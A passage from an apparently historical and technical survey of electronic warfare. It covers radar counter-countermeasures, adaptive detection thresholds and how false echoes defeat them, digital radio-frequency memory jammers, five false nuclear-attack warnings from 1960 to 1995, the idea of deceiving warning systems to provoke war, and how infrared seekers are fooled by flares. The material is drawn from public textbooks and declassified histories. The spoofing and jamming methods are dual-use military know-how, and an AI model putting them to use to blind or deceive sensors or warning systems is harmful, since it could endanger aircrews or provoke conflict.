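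Nine successes in nine flights are weak evidence by themselves, because they establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is above about 72 per cent. The comparison with quiet targets is also flawed, since the figures for quiet targets came from Talos's whole firing history, which presumably includes the older seekers. And the people who reported the results had worked on the missile. The Corona trials are stronger evidence because a separate group with access to the design spent years looking for settings that would make the seeker fail.

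The result covers only self-protection jammers, which the target itself carries, and Hyatt warns that some later missiles did not do as well. Monopulse also assumes that the wave comes from a single point, and the target's own equipment can violate that assumption. *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, describes a countermeasure called cross-eye, in which two linked transmitters some distance apart distort the arriving wave so that the tracker misjudges its direction. Masters calls it effective in one passage and only marginally effective in another.

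Decoys remained a problem. In one Talos test, the target was an aircraft with a noise jammer, and four more jammers stood on the ground. The missile passed close to the aircraft and then hit one of the ground jammers. Gulick and colleagues count this as a success because the seeker followed one source among several, as its designers intended. A live warhead might have destroyed the aircraft as the missile passed. But a pilot who releases or tows a small jammer is trying to make the missile hit that jammer instead of the aircraft.

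A signal-processing method by James Hanson, another engineer at the laboratory, later produced separate tracks for a target and a stronger jammer beside it, where ordinary processing had produced one track on the jammer. But this was a test in an echo-free chamber, and separating the two objects does not identify which one is the aircraft. The laboratory had concluded in the early 1960s that no single sensor would overcome such countermeasures, and it relied instead on the second rule of the doctrine. The Rolling Airframe Missile, for example, homes on radio signals at first and on infrared for the last few seconds, so a decoy has to be convincing in both.

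### Taking away the opponent's choices

Masters lists more than 50 ECCM techniques for radar. Farina's *Radar Handbook* chapter, *Electronic Counter-Countermeasures*, sorts them by the part of the radar that uses them: antenna, transmitter, receiver or signal processing. To judge whether a technique will last, it is more useful to ask which of the opponent's choices it removes.

A radar that stays on one frequency allows the opponent to concentrate all its jamming power there. A frequency-agile radar changes frequency at random from one pulse to the next, so the jammer has to cover the whole band. If the receiver accepts 1 megahertz and the radar hops across 200 megahertz, only a two-hundredth of the jamming gets in, and the burn-through range grows about fourteenfold. Jammers had caught up with Würzburg crews who retuned by hand, but a change at every pulse leaves them no time to follow.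 Secrecy also helps. Britain's Type 85 early-warning radar could produce 60 frequencies from 12 transmitting tubes, but its operators used only four of the tubes in peacetime so that Soviet listeners could not learn which frequencies to expect in war.

Pulse compression works against jamming that does not match the exact form of the pulse. The radar transmits a long pulse of n short segments and flips the phase of some of them according to a code. The receiver undoes the flips and adds the segments. In an echo, the segments line up, so the amplitude grows by a factor of n. Noise does not match the code, so its amplitude grows only by √n, and the ratio of echo power to noise power rises by a factor of n. A pulse of 100 one-microsecond segments therefore has a hundredfold advantage over a single one-microsecond pulse of the same transmitter power, and it still measures distance in steps of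 about 150 metres. The Applied Physics Laboratory added a feature of this kind, with a random code, to some of the Navy's fire-control radars.

Antennas also receive a little from directions in which they are not pointing. Through these weak patches of sensitivity, called sidelobes, a strong jammer can reach the receiver from almost anywhere, and its false echoes seem to come from wherever the main beam happens to point. Sidelobe blanking uses a small second antenna that receives about equally from all sides. A signal that is stronger in the small antenna than in the main one cannot have come through the main beam, so the radar discards it. Against continuous noise this would discard everything, and the remedy there is cancellation. If the jamming has amplitude aJ in the main antenna and bJ in the small one, the radar multiplies the second signal by a/b and subtracts:

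aJ − (a/b) × bJ = 0.

An echo in the main beam is almost unchanged, because the small antenna hardly receives it. The radar finds the ratio a/b automatically and needs one more small antenna for each additional jammer. (Masters uses "cancellation" to mean blanking.) Both techniques limit the directions from which an opponent can jam, but neither helps when the jammer is in the main beam with the target.

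Leading-edge tracking protects a radar's measurement of distance. A tracking radar accepts signals only during a short interval, the range gate, around the predicted arrival of the next echo. In range-gate pull-off, a repeater on the aircraft first returns a copy of the pulse that is stronger than the echo and almost coincides with it, so the gate settles on the copy. The repeater then delays each copy a little more, drawing the gate away from the aircraft, and finally switches off, leaving the gate empty. But a repeater takes time to respond, so the first part of the combined signal is still the true echo. A radar that tracks this leading edge instead of the peak keeps tracking the aircraft. The same circuit helps against chaff, which trails behind an approaching aircraft.

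An opponent can get round this by predicting the next pulse from earlier ones and transmitting a "cover" pulse that begins before the true echo and ends after it. The prediction works only if the pulses are regularly timed. If the radar randomly varies the interval between pulses by as little as a microsecond, the predicted position is wrong by up to 150 metres. Together the two techniques prevent a repeater from placing a convincing false target in front of the real one.

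Masters also describes simpler checks, each of which removes a smaller choice:

| Technique | What the radar does | What the opponent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning on reception only | Keeps its transmitted beam still and scans with the receiving antenna | The scan rate, which he could otherwise measure and imitate |
| Separate antennas | Receives at some distance from the transmitter | A transmitter that shows him where to aim his jamming |
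| Changing polarisation | Varies the orientation of its radio waves | The use of a jammer with one fixed orientation |
| Speed comparison | Compares the Doppler shift with the rate at which distance changes | False targets whose two speeds disagree |
| Acceleration limit | Rejects movements that no aircraft could make | Sudden jumps of a false target |
| Upper threshold | Rejects signals that are too strong to be echoes | Very powerful false pulses |

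According to Masters, jammer designers moved from noise to deception as they became more skilled, then returned to noise as radars became better at rejecting deception. Noise contains no false target for a radar to expose, but it raises the background against which the processor must decide which signals to report.

### A threshold that follows the noise

Jamming causes many false alarms when a radar's detection threshold is fixed. The usual remedy is constant-false-alarm-rate processing, which sets the threshold from the noise. Finn and Johnson (1968) worked out the theory in *Adaptive Detection Mode*, mainly for natural clutter.

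For each cell that it tests, the processor measures the power in N neighbouring cells, takes the mean and multiplies it by a constant:

threshold = α × mean of the N neighbouring cells.

It skips the cells right beside the one under test, because a large target may spill into them. The remaining task is to choose α. If μ is the mean noise power, the noise in one cell exceeds a level T with probability exp(−T/μ). The threshold here is itself random, since it depends on the neighbours, so the false-alarm probability Pfa is the average of exp(−T/μ) over all the values they might take. Each neighbour contributes an independent factor of 1/(1 + α/N). Multiplying the N factors gives

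Pfa = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and therefore α = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1).

The noise power μ cancels out, so the false-alarm probability stays at the chosen value however strong the noise is, as long as the noise is equally strong in all the cells.

For 16 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, α is about 21.9. If the designer knew the noise power exactly, a threshold of 13.8 times the mean would be enough. The threshold has to be higher because the noise is estimated from just 16 samples, and the difference shrinks as the number of samples grows. With 30 cells, according to Finn and Johnson, the radar typically needs less than 1 decibel (about a quarter) more signal than it would if the noise power were known exactly.

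The echo of a real aircraft or missile varies as it turns, because reflections from its different parts reinforce or cancel each other. Engineers call a target Swerling I, after the analyst Peter Swerling, if the strength of its echo changes at random from one scan to the next but stays steady within each scan. If S is its average signal-to-noise ratio, the probability of detection is

Pd = [1 + α/(N(1 + S))]^(−N).

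At a ratio of 100, or 20 decibels, this comes to about 0.81. Now suppose that an opponent's jamming raises the noise tenfold, so that S falls to 10. A fixed threshold and an adaptive one give very different results:

| | Detection, no jamming | False alarms, no jamming | Detection, tenfold noise | False alarms, tenfold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 13.8 × the original noise | 0.87 | 1 in a million | 0.88 | 1 in 4 |
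| Adaptive threshold, 16 neighbours | 0.81 | 1 in a million | 0.15 | 1 in a million |

A radar with a million cells and a fixed threshold would report about 250,000 false targets on every scan, which makes its good detection figure useless. The adaptive radar still reports only about one false target per scan, but it misses the real target 85% of the time. If the opponent raises the noise a hundredfold, the chance of detection falls to about one in 4,000, while the false-alarm rate stays the same.

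In a warning system, the adaptive threshold protects commanders from false warnings but causes the radar to miss missiles. Repeated scans can recover some of the lost detections. A target with a 0.15 chance of detection on each scan has about a 0.81 chance of appearing at least once in ten scans, the same as on a single scan without jamming. But ten scans at ten seconds each take 100 seconds, and only a strategic radar might be able to wait that long. False alarms also accumulate over the ten scans, so one appearance in ten is weak evidence of a missile.

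The failure can also go unnoticed. A display that shows only threshold crossings has no bright line to reveal the jammer, so it looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. The raised threshold is a sign of trouble, but officers will see it only if the system is designed to report it.

An opponent who understands the method can do better than broadcasting noise by placing false echoes in the neighbouring cells, which raises the mean and therefore the threshold. Two false echoes, each as strong as the target's echo and varying in the same way, reduce the probability of detection from 0.81 to about 0.15. A tenfold increase in noise everywhere has the same effect but takes much more transmitted energy. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) shows by simulation that strong interference in the neighbouring cells seriously harms this kind of detector. Averaging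 over more cells dilutes a false echo. Finn and Johnson calculated that, with 100 cells, one additional target causes a loss of about 1 decibel in the worst case they considered.

Another remedy replaces the mean with a single value from the ranked list of neighbours, such as the 12th smallest of 16. That value is still ordinary noise when there are up to four strong false echoes, but a fifth makes it a false echo, so an informed opponent would send five. Weinberg calculated that this detector is also somewhat less sensitive than the averaging one when there is no interference.

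Chaff can also disturb the false-alarm rate. For example, a cell just inside the edge of a chaff cloud might have an echo ten times as strong as the noise. Half of its neighbours lie in the cloud and half in clear air, so their mean is too low for the cell under test. Finn and Johnson's formula for uneven backgrounds then gives a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 2,800, instead of the 1 in a million the designer specified. Levanon's Tel Aviv University lecture *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)* describes a variant that averages the neighbours on each side separately and uses the larger mean. This reduces false alarms at such edges but makes it easier for a strong echo to mask a weak one. Using the smaller mean has the opposite effects.

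The formula for α also depends on the statistics of the background. It suited the coarse radars of the 1960s, in which each cell covered a large patch of sea and the sum of many small reflections behaved like receiver noise. Weinberg explains that as cells became smaller, single strong reflections became much more common, and the old detectors either lost their constant false-alarm rate or missed too many targets. Theorists have since found detectors that keep the rate constant for several other kinds of clutter. Averaging remains a standard baseline, and *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array*, a radar simulation paper from 2025, uses the same formula with 56 neighbours. All these detectors keep the rate constant only for backgrounds that fit the designer's assumptions, and an opponent has a strong incentive to create one that does not.

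### Digital radio-frequency memory

Deception became less effective in the 1970s partly because radars became coherent, which means they kept track of their signals' phase. Pulse compression and Doppler processing both add up echoes according to phase. Calatrava and colleagues explain that the repeaters of the time could still steal a range gate, but their copies did not keep the right phase, so this processing did not strengthen them. A true echo could be much stronger than a false one after processing, even if the false one was stronger at the antenna. Masters noted in 1981 that a jammer would have to be coherent too, and that this was difficult.

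Digital radio-frequency memory, which arrived in the 1990s, made it possible to create a false target whose range and speed agree. The device shifts an incoming radar pulse to a lower frequency, samples it rapidly and stores the samples as numbers. After a delay chosen by a computer, it converts the numbers back into a radio signal and transmits it. The copy is nearly perfect, including its phase, so if a coded pulse gives a true echo a hundredfold advantage over noise, the copy gets the same advantage. The device can also advance the phase slightly from one pulse to the next, which adds a false Doppler shift that matches the changing delay. The false target then passes when the radar compares its Doppler speed with its change in range.

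Range-gate pull-off is an old trick that has returned with better equipment but still works on the same principle. According to Calatrava and colleagues, the first versions were non-coherent, later ones were coherent, and current ones use optimisation to choose the false movements most likely to succeed.

Coherence protected radars only until jammers improved enough to match it. Defences held up better when they relied on something the opponent did not yet know, or on the opponent's location.

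A jammer's memory can only replay a pulse it has already received. If the radar changes its frequency, timing and code at random, a copy of the last pulse no longer matches, and a copy of the current one arrives after the true echo. Frequency agility, random timing and leading-edge tracking therefore still help. Jammers have shortened this delay by sampling and replaying pieces of a pulse while the rest is still arriving, and radar designers have responded with codes that vary more, including within the pulse.

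Direction is harder still to falsify. An aircraft can delay its copy of the pulse by 20 microseconds and appear to be 3 kilometres farther away, but the signal still comes from the aircraft, and a monopulse radar still points at it. If a second radar observes the aircraft at right angles to the first, and the aircraft uses the same delay against both, each radar places the false target 3 kilometres beyond the aircraft along its own line of sight. The two reported positions are then more than 4 kilometres apart. No choice of delays can make the false positions agree, because the two lines of sight cross only at the aircraft.

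## 1960–2026: False warnings of nuclear attack and what caused them

Sensors built to warn of nuclear attack have never had to detect one, but several times they or their computers have reported an attack that was not happening. Official histories and inquiries describe five of these false warnings in enough detail to trace most of what went wrong.

### The moon over Thule

The United States ordered its first missile-warning radars in the months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was to have sites in Greenland, Alaska and England. At the Greenland site, the first, near Thule, four fixed antennas swept two flat fans of radio pulses across the Arctic sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would work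 out its path and roughly where it would land.

On 5 October 1960, days after the Thule radar began operating, the alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to level five, then the highest. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified official history, the radar had detected the rising moon. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, compared with about 0.03 seconds for one from the edge of the radar's intended range, 2,500 nautical miles away. The radar sent many more pulses in that time, so the moon's echo could look like a recent pulse returning from a nearer object.

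No prediction of an impact point followed, and NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The timing was also wrong for a missile, because the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper one and a missile would take a minute or two. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the popular version, in which the radar indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray doesn't mention that figure, and neither does *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. The study adds that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber and missile force, also dismissed the alarm.

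Engineers stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment inside the site produced reports in only one fan, so the staff could discount them. Satellites and their debris crossed both fans, as missiles would, and needed another filter in July 1961. Like the Navy's early fixes for jammers, each filter dealt with a problem that had already occurred.

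### Test data and a faulty chip

By the late 1970s, NORAD's computers collected reports from infrared satellites as well as radars, and passed the results to SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. On 9 November 1979, the screens at these posts showed Soviet missiles, 1,400 of them at one stage according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The sensors had detected no missiles, but software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the computers had somehow fed the live display.

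NORAD never found out exactly what happened. In a letter to the head of the Air Force, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had not reproduced the failure, which might have been human error, computer error or both. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers found the error by asking the radar sites, which had detected no attack, and by checking the satellite data. The alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD then moved its software tests to a separate facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

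Simulated or test data also caused other false warnings. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a demonstration for a visiting party official at a Soviet radar in January 1978. The commander ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff. The army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, Soviet equipment treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real. *False Events* (1980), a Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum, records that in March 1980, four months after NORAD's own false warning, a simulated target at a new American radar that was not yet in service led NORAD to convene a conference.

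A faulty chip caused the false alarms of mid-1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip, which was in the equipment that assembled these messages, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the results to President Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed 2, then 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

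Officers doubted the display almost from the start. The command posts were receiving different numbers, NORAD's own screens were clear, and the direct lines from the sensors showed nothing. Even so, the conference of senior officers did not close until 32 minutes after the first display. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again, and this alert lasted 17 minutes.

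Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists the repairs. These included a different format for line tests and a screen that showed NORAD what it was sending. Engineers also added an error-detecting code called a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a number from the contents of each message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a faulty chip changes digits at random, the two numbers will almost always differ. The check would not catch a forger who knew the method, because the forger could attach the right number.

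False reports were still occurring about four years after the repairs, according to testimony published as GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

### Sunlight and a research rocket

Soviet warning satellites viewed the American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc, where a rising missile would show up against dark space. On 26 September 1983 the system's software reported a launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm appears to have gone automatically to the General Staff.

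Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But pictures from the satellites did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. By his own account, he also reasoned that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system, which had entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable. PBS's estimate of less than ten minutes also applies to this alarm.

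A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. According to an article from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Moscow technical university, one satellite, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana. High clouds there could have reflected enough sunlight into the sensor to look as bright as a missile's exhaust, but the article calls this a guess.

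Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though many accounts credit him with doing so. Podvig finds no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act, and the most it could have obtained at that point was a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels for a launch order but did not launch anything.

In the last of the five cases, the sensor detected a real rocket. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway, and the Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk tracked it as it climbed towards a height of about 1,500 kilometres. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any that had flown from the site before. The system generated an alarm, which again probably lasted less than ten minutes. The rocket was heading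 towards the North Pole, so continued tracking would have shown that it was not going to land on Russia.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal during the alarm. Podvig thinks this is unlikely. No disinterested source has confirmed Yeltsin's claim, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to him a day later.

### Causes

| False warning | What set it off | What let it through | Class |
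|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Echoes from the moon | Nobody had designed the processing to exclude them | Environment |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack data | Tests ran on the live system | Systematic failure |
| NORAD, 1980 | A failed chip | Line tests looked like warnings, and no software checked them on the way out | Random hardware failure, with a systematic one behind it |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight, probably reflected by cloud | Software misread the signal | Environment, with a systematic failure behind it |
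| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A real but harmless rocket | The notice did not reach the operators | Environment, with a procedural mistake behind it |

Only one of the five began with a broken part, and even there the chip could not have announced an attack if the line tests had used a different format. The GAO put the failures of both 1979 and 1980 down to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. (Brown told Carter that the suspected chip would not fail again under test, so the hardware explanation is itself a little uncertain.)

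"Environment" and "systematic failure" overlap more than the table shows. Thule's processing would have raised the alarm at any similar moonrise until somebody changed the processing, as with a systematic failure. The label "environmental" adds only that nobody chose the conditions that triggered the alarm.

Minor cases far outnumbered the famous ones. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four went to the next level, which brought in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of these followed the false warnings of November and June. The third took place after a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine's missile. The fourth took place after a Soviet submarine crew fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one seemed for a time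 to be on a path that might reach the United States. The highest-level conference, which would include the president, had never been held.

### No known deception

Investigators and historians did not find that anyone had deliberately deceived the system in any of these cases. The claim that no publicly known major false warning came from deliberate deception therefore holds, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

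The record of false warnings is incomplete, partly because of secrecy. Podvig calls documents on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages produced by its own computers and communications, which its spokesmen thought might occur two or three times a year. Accounts of well-known incidents also conflict. In the National Security Archive's 2012 account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, during the alarm of November 1979 to report 2,200 missiles, but Kimball (2019) places the call on 3 June 1980. NORAD could not reproduce the 1979 failure, so no one has fully proved that it was an accident,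 although no inquiry has suggested sabotage.

The absence of war matters more. Moonrises and chip failures happen in peacetime, so 66 years of operation have given accidents plenty of opportunity. But a state that knew how to blind or fool an opponent's warning system would have good reason to save the method for a war, as Britain and Germany both did with chaff. The peacetime record is therefore almost no evidence of what would happen in a war. Sixty-six years without a deception would show with 95 per cent confidence that deceptions happen less than about once every 22 years, but only if they arrived at random.

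American tests of BMEWS are more informative. The Air Force's 1957 requirement had called for ECCM devices, but according to Ray, the radars' need for them was recognized in tests in the summer of 1961, when Thule was already on duty. The Air Defense Command then asked for ten fixes costing more than $40 million. Three cheap ones were in place by May 1962, including a noise monitor, presumably to show operators when jamming was hiding targets. The Pentagon expected to finish the rest in 1966, and in 1964 it was still paying for a feasibility study of sidelobe cancellation. The country's main missile-warning radars were therefore on duty for several years without protection that the Air Force considered necessary, though no opponent is known to have taken advantage.

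### Two kinds of sensor

The main American safeguard against a false warning is a rule called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites and ground radars, which work on different physics, should both detect an attack before commanders treat it as confirmed. Hart and Goldwater describe the combination as a cross-check for ambiguous data.

A natural source that looks like a missile to an infrared sensor rarely looks like one to radar, and vice versa. Sunlit cloud can look as hot as an exhaust plume, but radar will not find an object climbing out of it. The moon returns a radar echo but produces no burst of heat over a missile field. Thule had no infrared cross-check in 1960 because the first operational American infrared satellite did not reach orbit until 1971. According to another article from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, the satellites' most important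 service up to 2000 was showing that nobody had launched any missiles.

The satellites served the same purpose in 1979 and 1980, against errors of a different kind. Both times the false missiles arose in computers that handled the sensors' data, so it did not matter what physical signal the sensors measured. The command posts could expose the error because the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles also reported to them directly, without going through NORAD. The other radars, including those at Thule and Clear, did not. If a false report of intercontinental missiles entered the system at NORAD, the command posts could check it against the satellites, but not against the radars that were supposed to confirm it, unless someone telephoned the radar sites.

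To fool both sensors from outside, a deceiver would have to give them consistent false signals. The satellites would have to detect a source as bright as a missile's exhaust that appeared at a believable launch site, rose and accelerated like a rocket, and burned out at the right time. Minutes later, the radars would have to detect the right number of objects on paths that led back to the same site. Because a false echo always comes from the direction of its transmitter, the transmitter would have to be high above the Earth on the correct line of sight, and any second radar would have to detect the same objects on the same paths.

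A real rocket is the simplest thing that meets all these conditions. The Kuril launches and the Norwegian one set off false warnings without any intent to deceive. Both kinds of sensor can correctly detect a rocket without showing what it carries or why someone fired it. The alternative is to enter false data where the two streams meet, and the accidents of 1979 and 1980 suggest that this would work until someone checked a sensor directly.

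Requiring two confirmations also makes an attack easier to hide, because a deceiver must fool both sensors to create a false warning but only one to prevent confirmation of a real attack. (How much a second channel helps against accidental errors depends on whether the two fail independently, which civil safety standards treat in detail.) The United States reduced the risk from a hidden attack by letting crews prepare on an unconfirmed report, as SAC's did in June 1980. Afterwards SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor lines first, under most conditions. This made false alarms less disruptive but would have given a real attacker slightly more time before the crews started their engines.

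### Who would want to deceive a warning system

A state planning a surprise attack would want the other side to overlook its missiles, or at least to recognise them late. SAC kept part of its bomber force ready to take off within 15 minutes, the minimum warning BMEWS could provide. A deception that delayed recognition by ten minutes might therefore have caught many of the aircraft on the ground.

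Wainstein and colleagues thought it would be cheaper and less risky for an opponent to avoid the BMEWS radars than to spoof them, black them out or attack them. American commanders might read interference as a sign that missiles were coming, which would spoil the surprise. Missiles on low paths could stay out of the radars' view, and so could weapons that travelled part of the way round the Earth in orbit. Submarines could fire from off the American coast.

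This argument is convincing for noise jamming, which any operator can notice. It is weaker for deception that lets the sensors appear to be working normally, for instance by making a real launch resemble a harmless event that the processing is supposed to discard.

Warning systems also miss launches that nobody is trying to hide. A network that watched for disturbances in the upper atmosphere missed 12 of 210 Soviet test launches in 1966 and 1967. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concluded that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single missiles.

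An attacker might also cause harmless false alarms for a few weeks so that a real warning would be ignored. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not have this effect. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who had coped well with bad data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with bad data, but they did not claim to know the answer.

Few states would want their main opponent to believe a false warning, because they would suffer the retaliation. But a third state or group that expected to gain from a war between two nuclear powers might try to convince one of them that the other had attacked. Cold War strategists called the result catalytic war. The third party would have to imitate another country's missiles from a place where that country might plausibly launch them. This would be easier from the open sea than from a guarded missile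 field, since a launch at sea does not by itself reveal who fired. A single missile might not be enough, however. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after one nuclear explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident. No declassified record describes such an attempt, so the case for worrying about one rests only on motive.

A deceiver could choose when to cause a false warning, whereas accidents happen regardless of politics and most will fall in quiet periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that in 1979 relations between Washington and Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in the tense autumn of 1983. Someone who wanted a false warning to succeed would wait for a crisis, when officers half expected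 an attack and would find the same display much harder to dismiss.

The danger of a false warning depends on whether a government would fire before anything had landed. Soviet procedure normally required evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch order, and a deceiver cannot supply that with false signals. Russia's published doctrine of 2020, however, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the November 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and he thinks the underlying procedure has probably not changed. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), people in the United States still interpret what the sensors report, although the Pentagon has announced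 plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other data for them. Such a tool would sit between the sensors and the officers, where the simulated missiles of 1979 and the stray twos of 1980 entered the system, and the officers would still need a way to check the sensors directly.

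## 1965–2026: Flares, heat-seeking missiles and aircraft missile warners

The crew of an aircraft under attack from a heat-seeking missile have only a few seconds to respond, whereas officers who doubted a warning of nuclear attack could telephone a radar site. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy textbook, dates the first use of such a missile to 24 September 1958, when Taiwanese fighters ambushed faster Chinese MiG-17s with American Sidewinders. The Soviet Union soon built an almost exact copy, the Atoll. In the late 1960s, armies began issuing heat-seeking missiles that a soldier could fire from the shoulder. These missiles typically carry less than a pound of explosive, but according to White they caused all American aircraft losses to missiles in Iraq and Afghanistan.

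### How a seeker finds a hot spot

In an early seeker, mirrors in the missile's nose form a small image of the scene on a spinning disk called a reticle, and a single detector behind the disk measures how much infrared gets through. Half of the disk has alternating clear and opaque spokes. The other half lets through 50% of the infrared at every point.

Suppose the disk turns 100 times a second and its spokes are spaced so that ten would fit around the full circle. While the image of a hot engine lies on the spoked half, the spokes chop it into a 1,000-hertz signal. The signal is steady while the image lies on the plain half. The detector produces 100 bursts of a 1,000-hertz tone each second, and the timing of the bursts within each turn gives the engine's direction from the centre of view. The seeker turns its mirrors in that direction until the image reaches the centre of the disk, where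 the spokes no longer chop it and the tone disappears.

The spokes also suppress sunlit clouds, which can be much brighter than an aircraft. A cloud's image covers several spokes at once, so the amount of radiation getting through hardly varies and the tone is weak. A flare has no such disadvantage, because its image is as small as an engine's. When both are in view, the seeker points between them, at

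θ = (Aθ₁ + Fθ₂) / (A + F),

where A and F are the brightness of the aircraft and the flare in the missile's waveband, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their directions. If the flare is four times as bright, the seeker points four-fifths of the way towards it. As the flare falls away, the aircraft's image moves towards the edge of the disk. If the field of view extends one degree from its centre, the aircraft leaves it when the two are 1.25 degrees apart, or 44 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres. Most of these missiles cannot search for a target again in flight, so the flare has saved the aircraft.

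A flare has to outshine the aircraft while the two are still close together, fall away slowly enough for the seeker to follow, and burn until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view. The most common US Navy flare has to fit in a tube 5.8 inches long and 1.4 inches across. A source that small can be bright enough only if it is extremely hot, so flare makers chose a mixture of magnesium and Teflon that burns at thousands of degrees and needs no air.

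Early flare use was crude. According to the Air Force Avionics Laboratory, when the Soviet SA-7 shoulder-launched missile reached South-East Asia, crews of slow American spotter aircraft responded by manoeuvring and firing flares from a hand-held pistol. An early American simulation study by Loughmiller recommended work on how a flare's brightness changes over time, on reducing its drag, and on sensing the attack to time the flare's release. Missile designers would later use brightness changes and drag to recognise flares.

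### Telling an aircraft from a flare

A flare's high temperature changes the colour of its radiation as well as the amount. By Planck's law, a surface at temperature T emits radiation at wavelength λ in proportion to

1 / (λ⁵ [exp(14,388/λT) − 1]),

with λ in micrometres and T in kelvins. Take a flare at 2,500 kelvins and engine metal at 900. The flare emits about 5.4 times as much at 2.5 micrometres as at 4.5, while the metal emits about 1.1 times as much. A seeker that measures both wavebands can divide one reading by the other. The size and distance of the source cancel, much as signal strength cancels in a monopulse radar, so making the flare bigger does not help. Apart from what the air absorbs, the ratio depends on temperature.

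Flare designers responded with cooler decoys made from pyrophoric materials, which react with oxygen in the air. These decoys match an aircraft's radiation more closely but are usually less bright. At 4.5 micrometres, a surface at 900 kelvins needs about 13 times the area to emit as much as one at 2,500 kelvins. The decoys' brightness also varies with altitude and airspeed. White considers them useful for aircraft that emit relatively little heat, or in combination with ordinary flares.

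A missile can also detect the sudden rise in brightness when a flare ignites. A flare has to outshine the aircraft before the two separate, so it reaches full brightness very quickly. But an aircraft lighting its afterburner also brightens suddenly, and White says that timing alone cannot identify a flare, so missiles use the rise to trigger other checks. A flare that brightens slowly can counter this method at long range, but at close range it may leave the missile's field of view before it is bright enough.

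A flare also falls behind the aircraft because it has no engine and air resistance slows it. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* lists this deceleration and the flare's position above or below the target among the properties that a seeker with a narrow view can use to reject flares. Radar can distinguish chaff from aircraft by the same physical difference. The method works best from the side, because when the missile is directly behind the aircraft, the flare slows mostly along the missile's line of sight. Flare designers can counter this method by adding propulsion. Aviation Week's *Flares Will Do More Than* describes a planned set of three decoys that includes one that flies ahead of the aircraft and one that does not burn.

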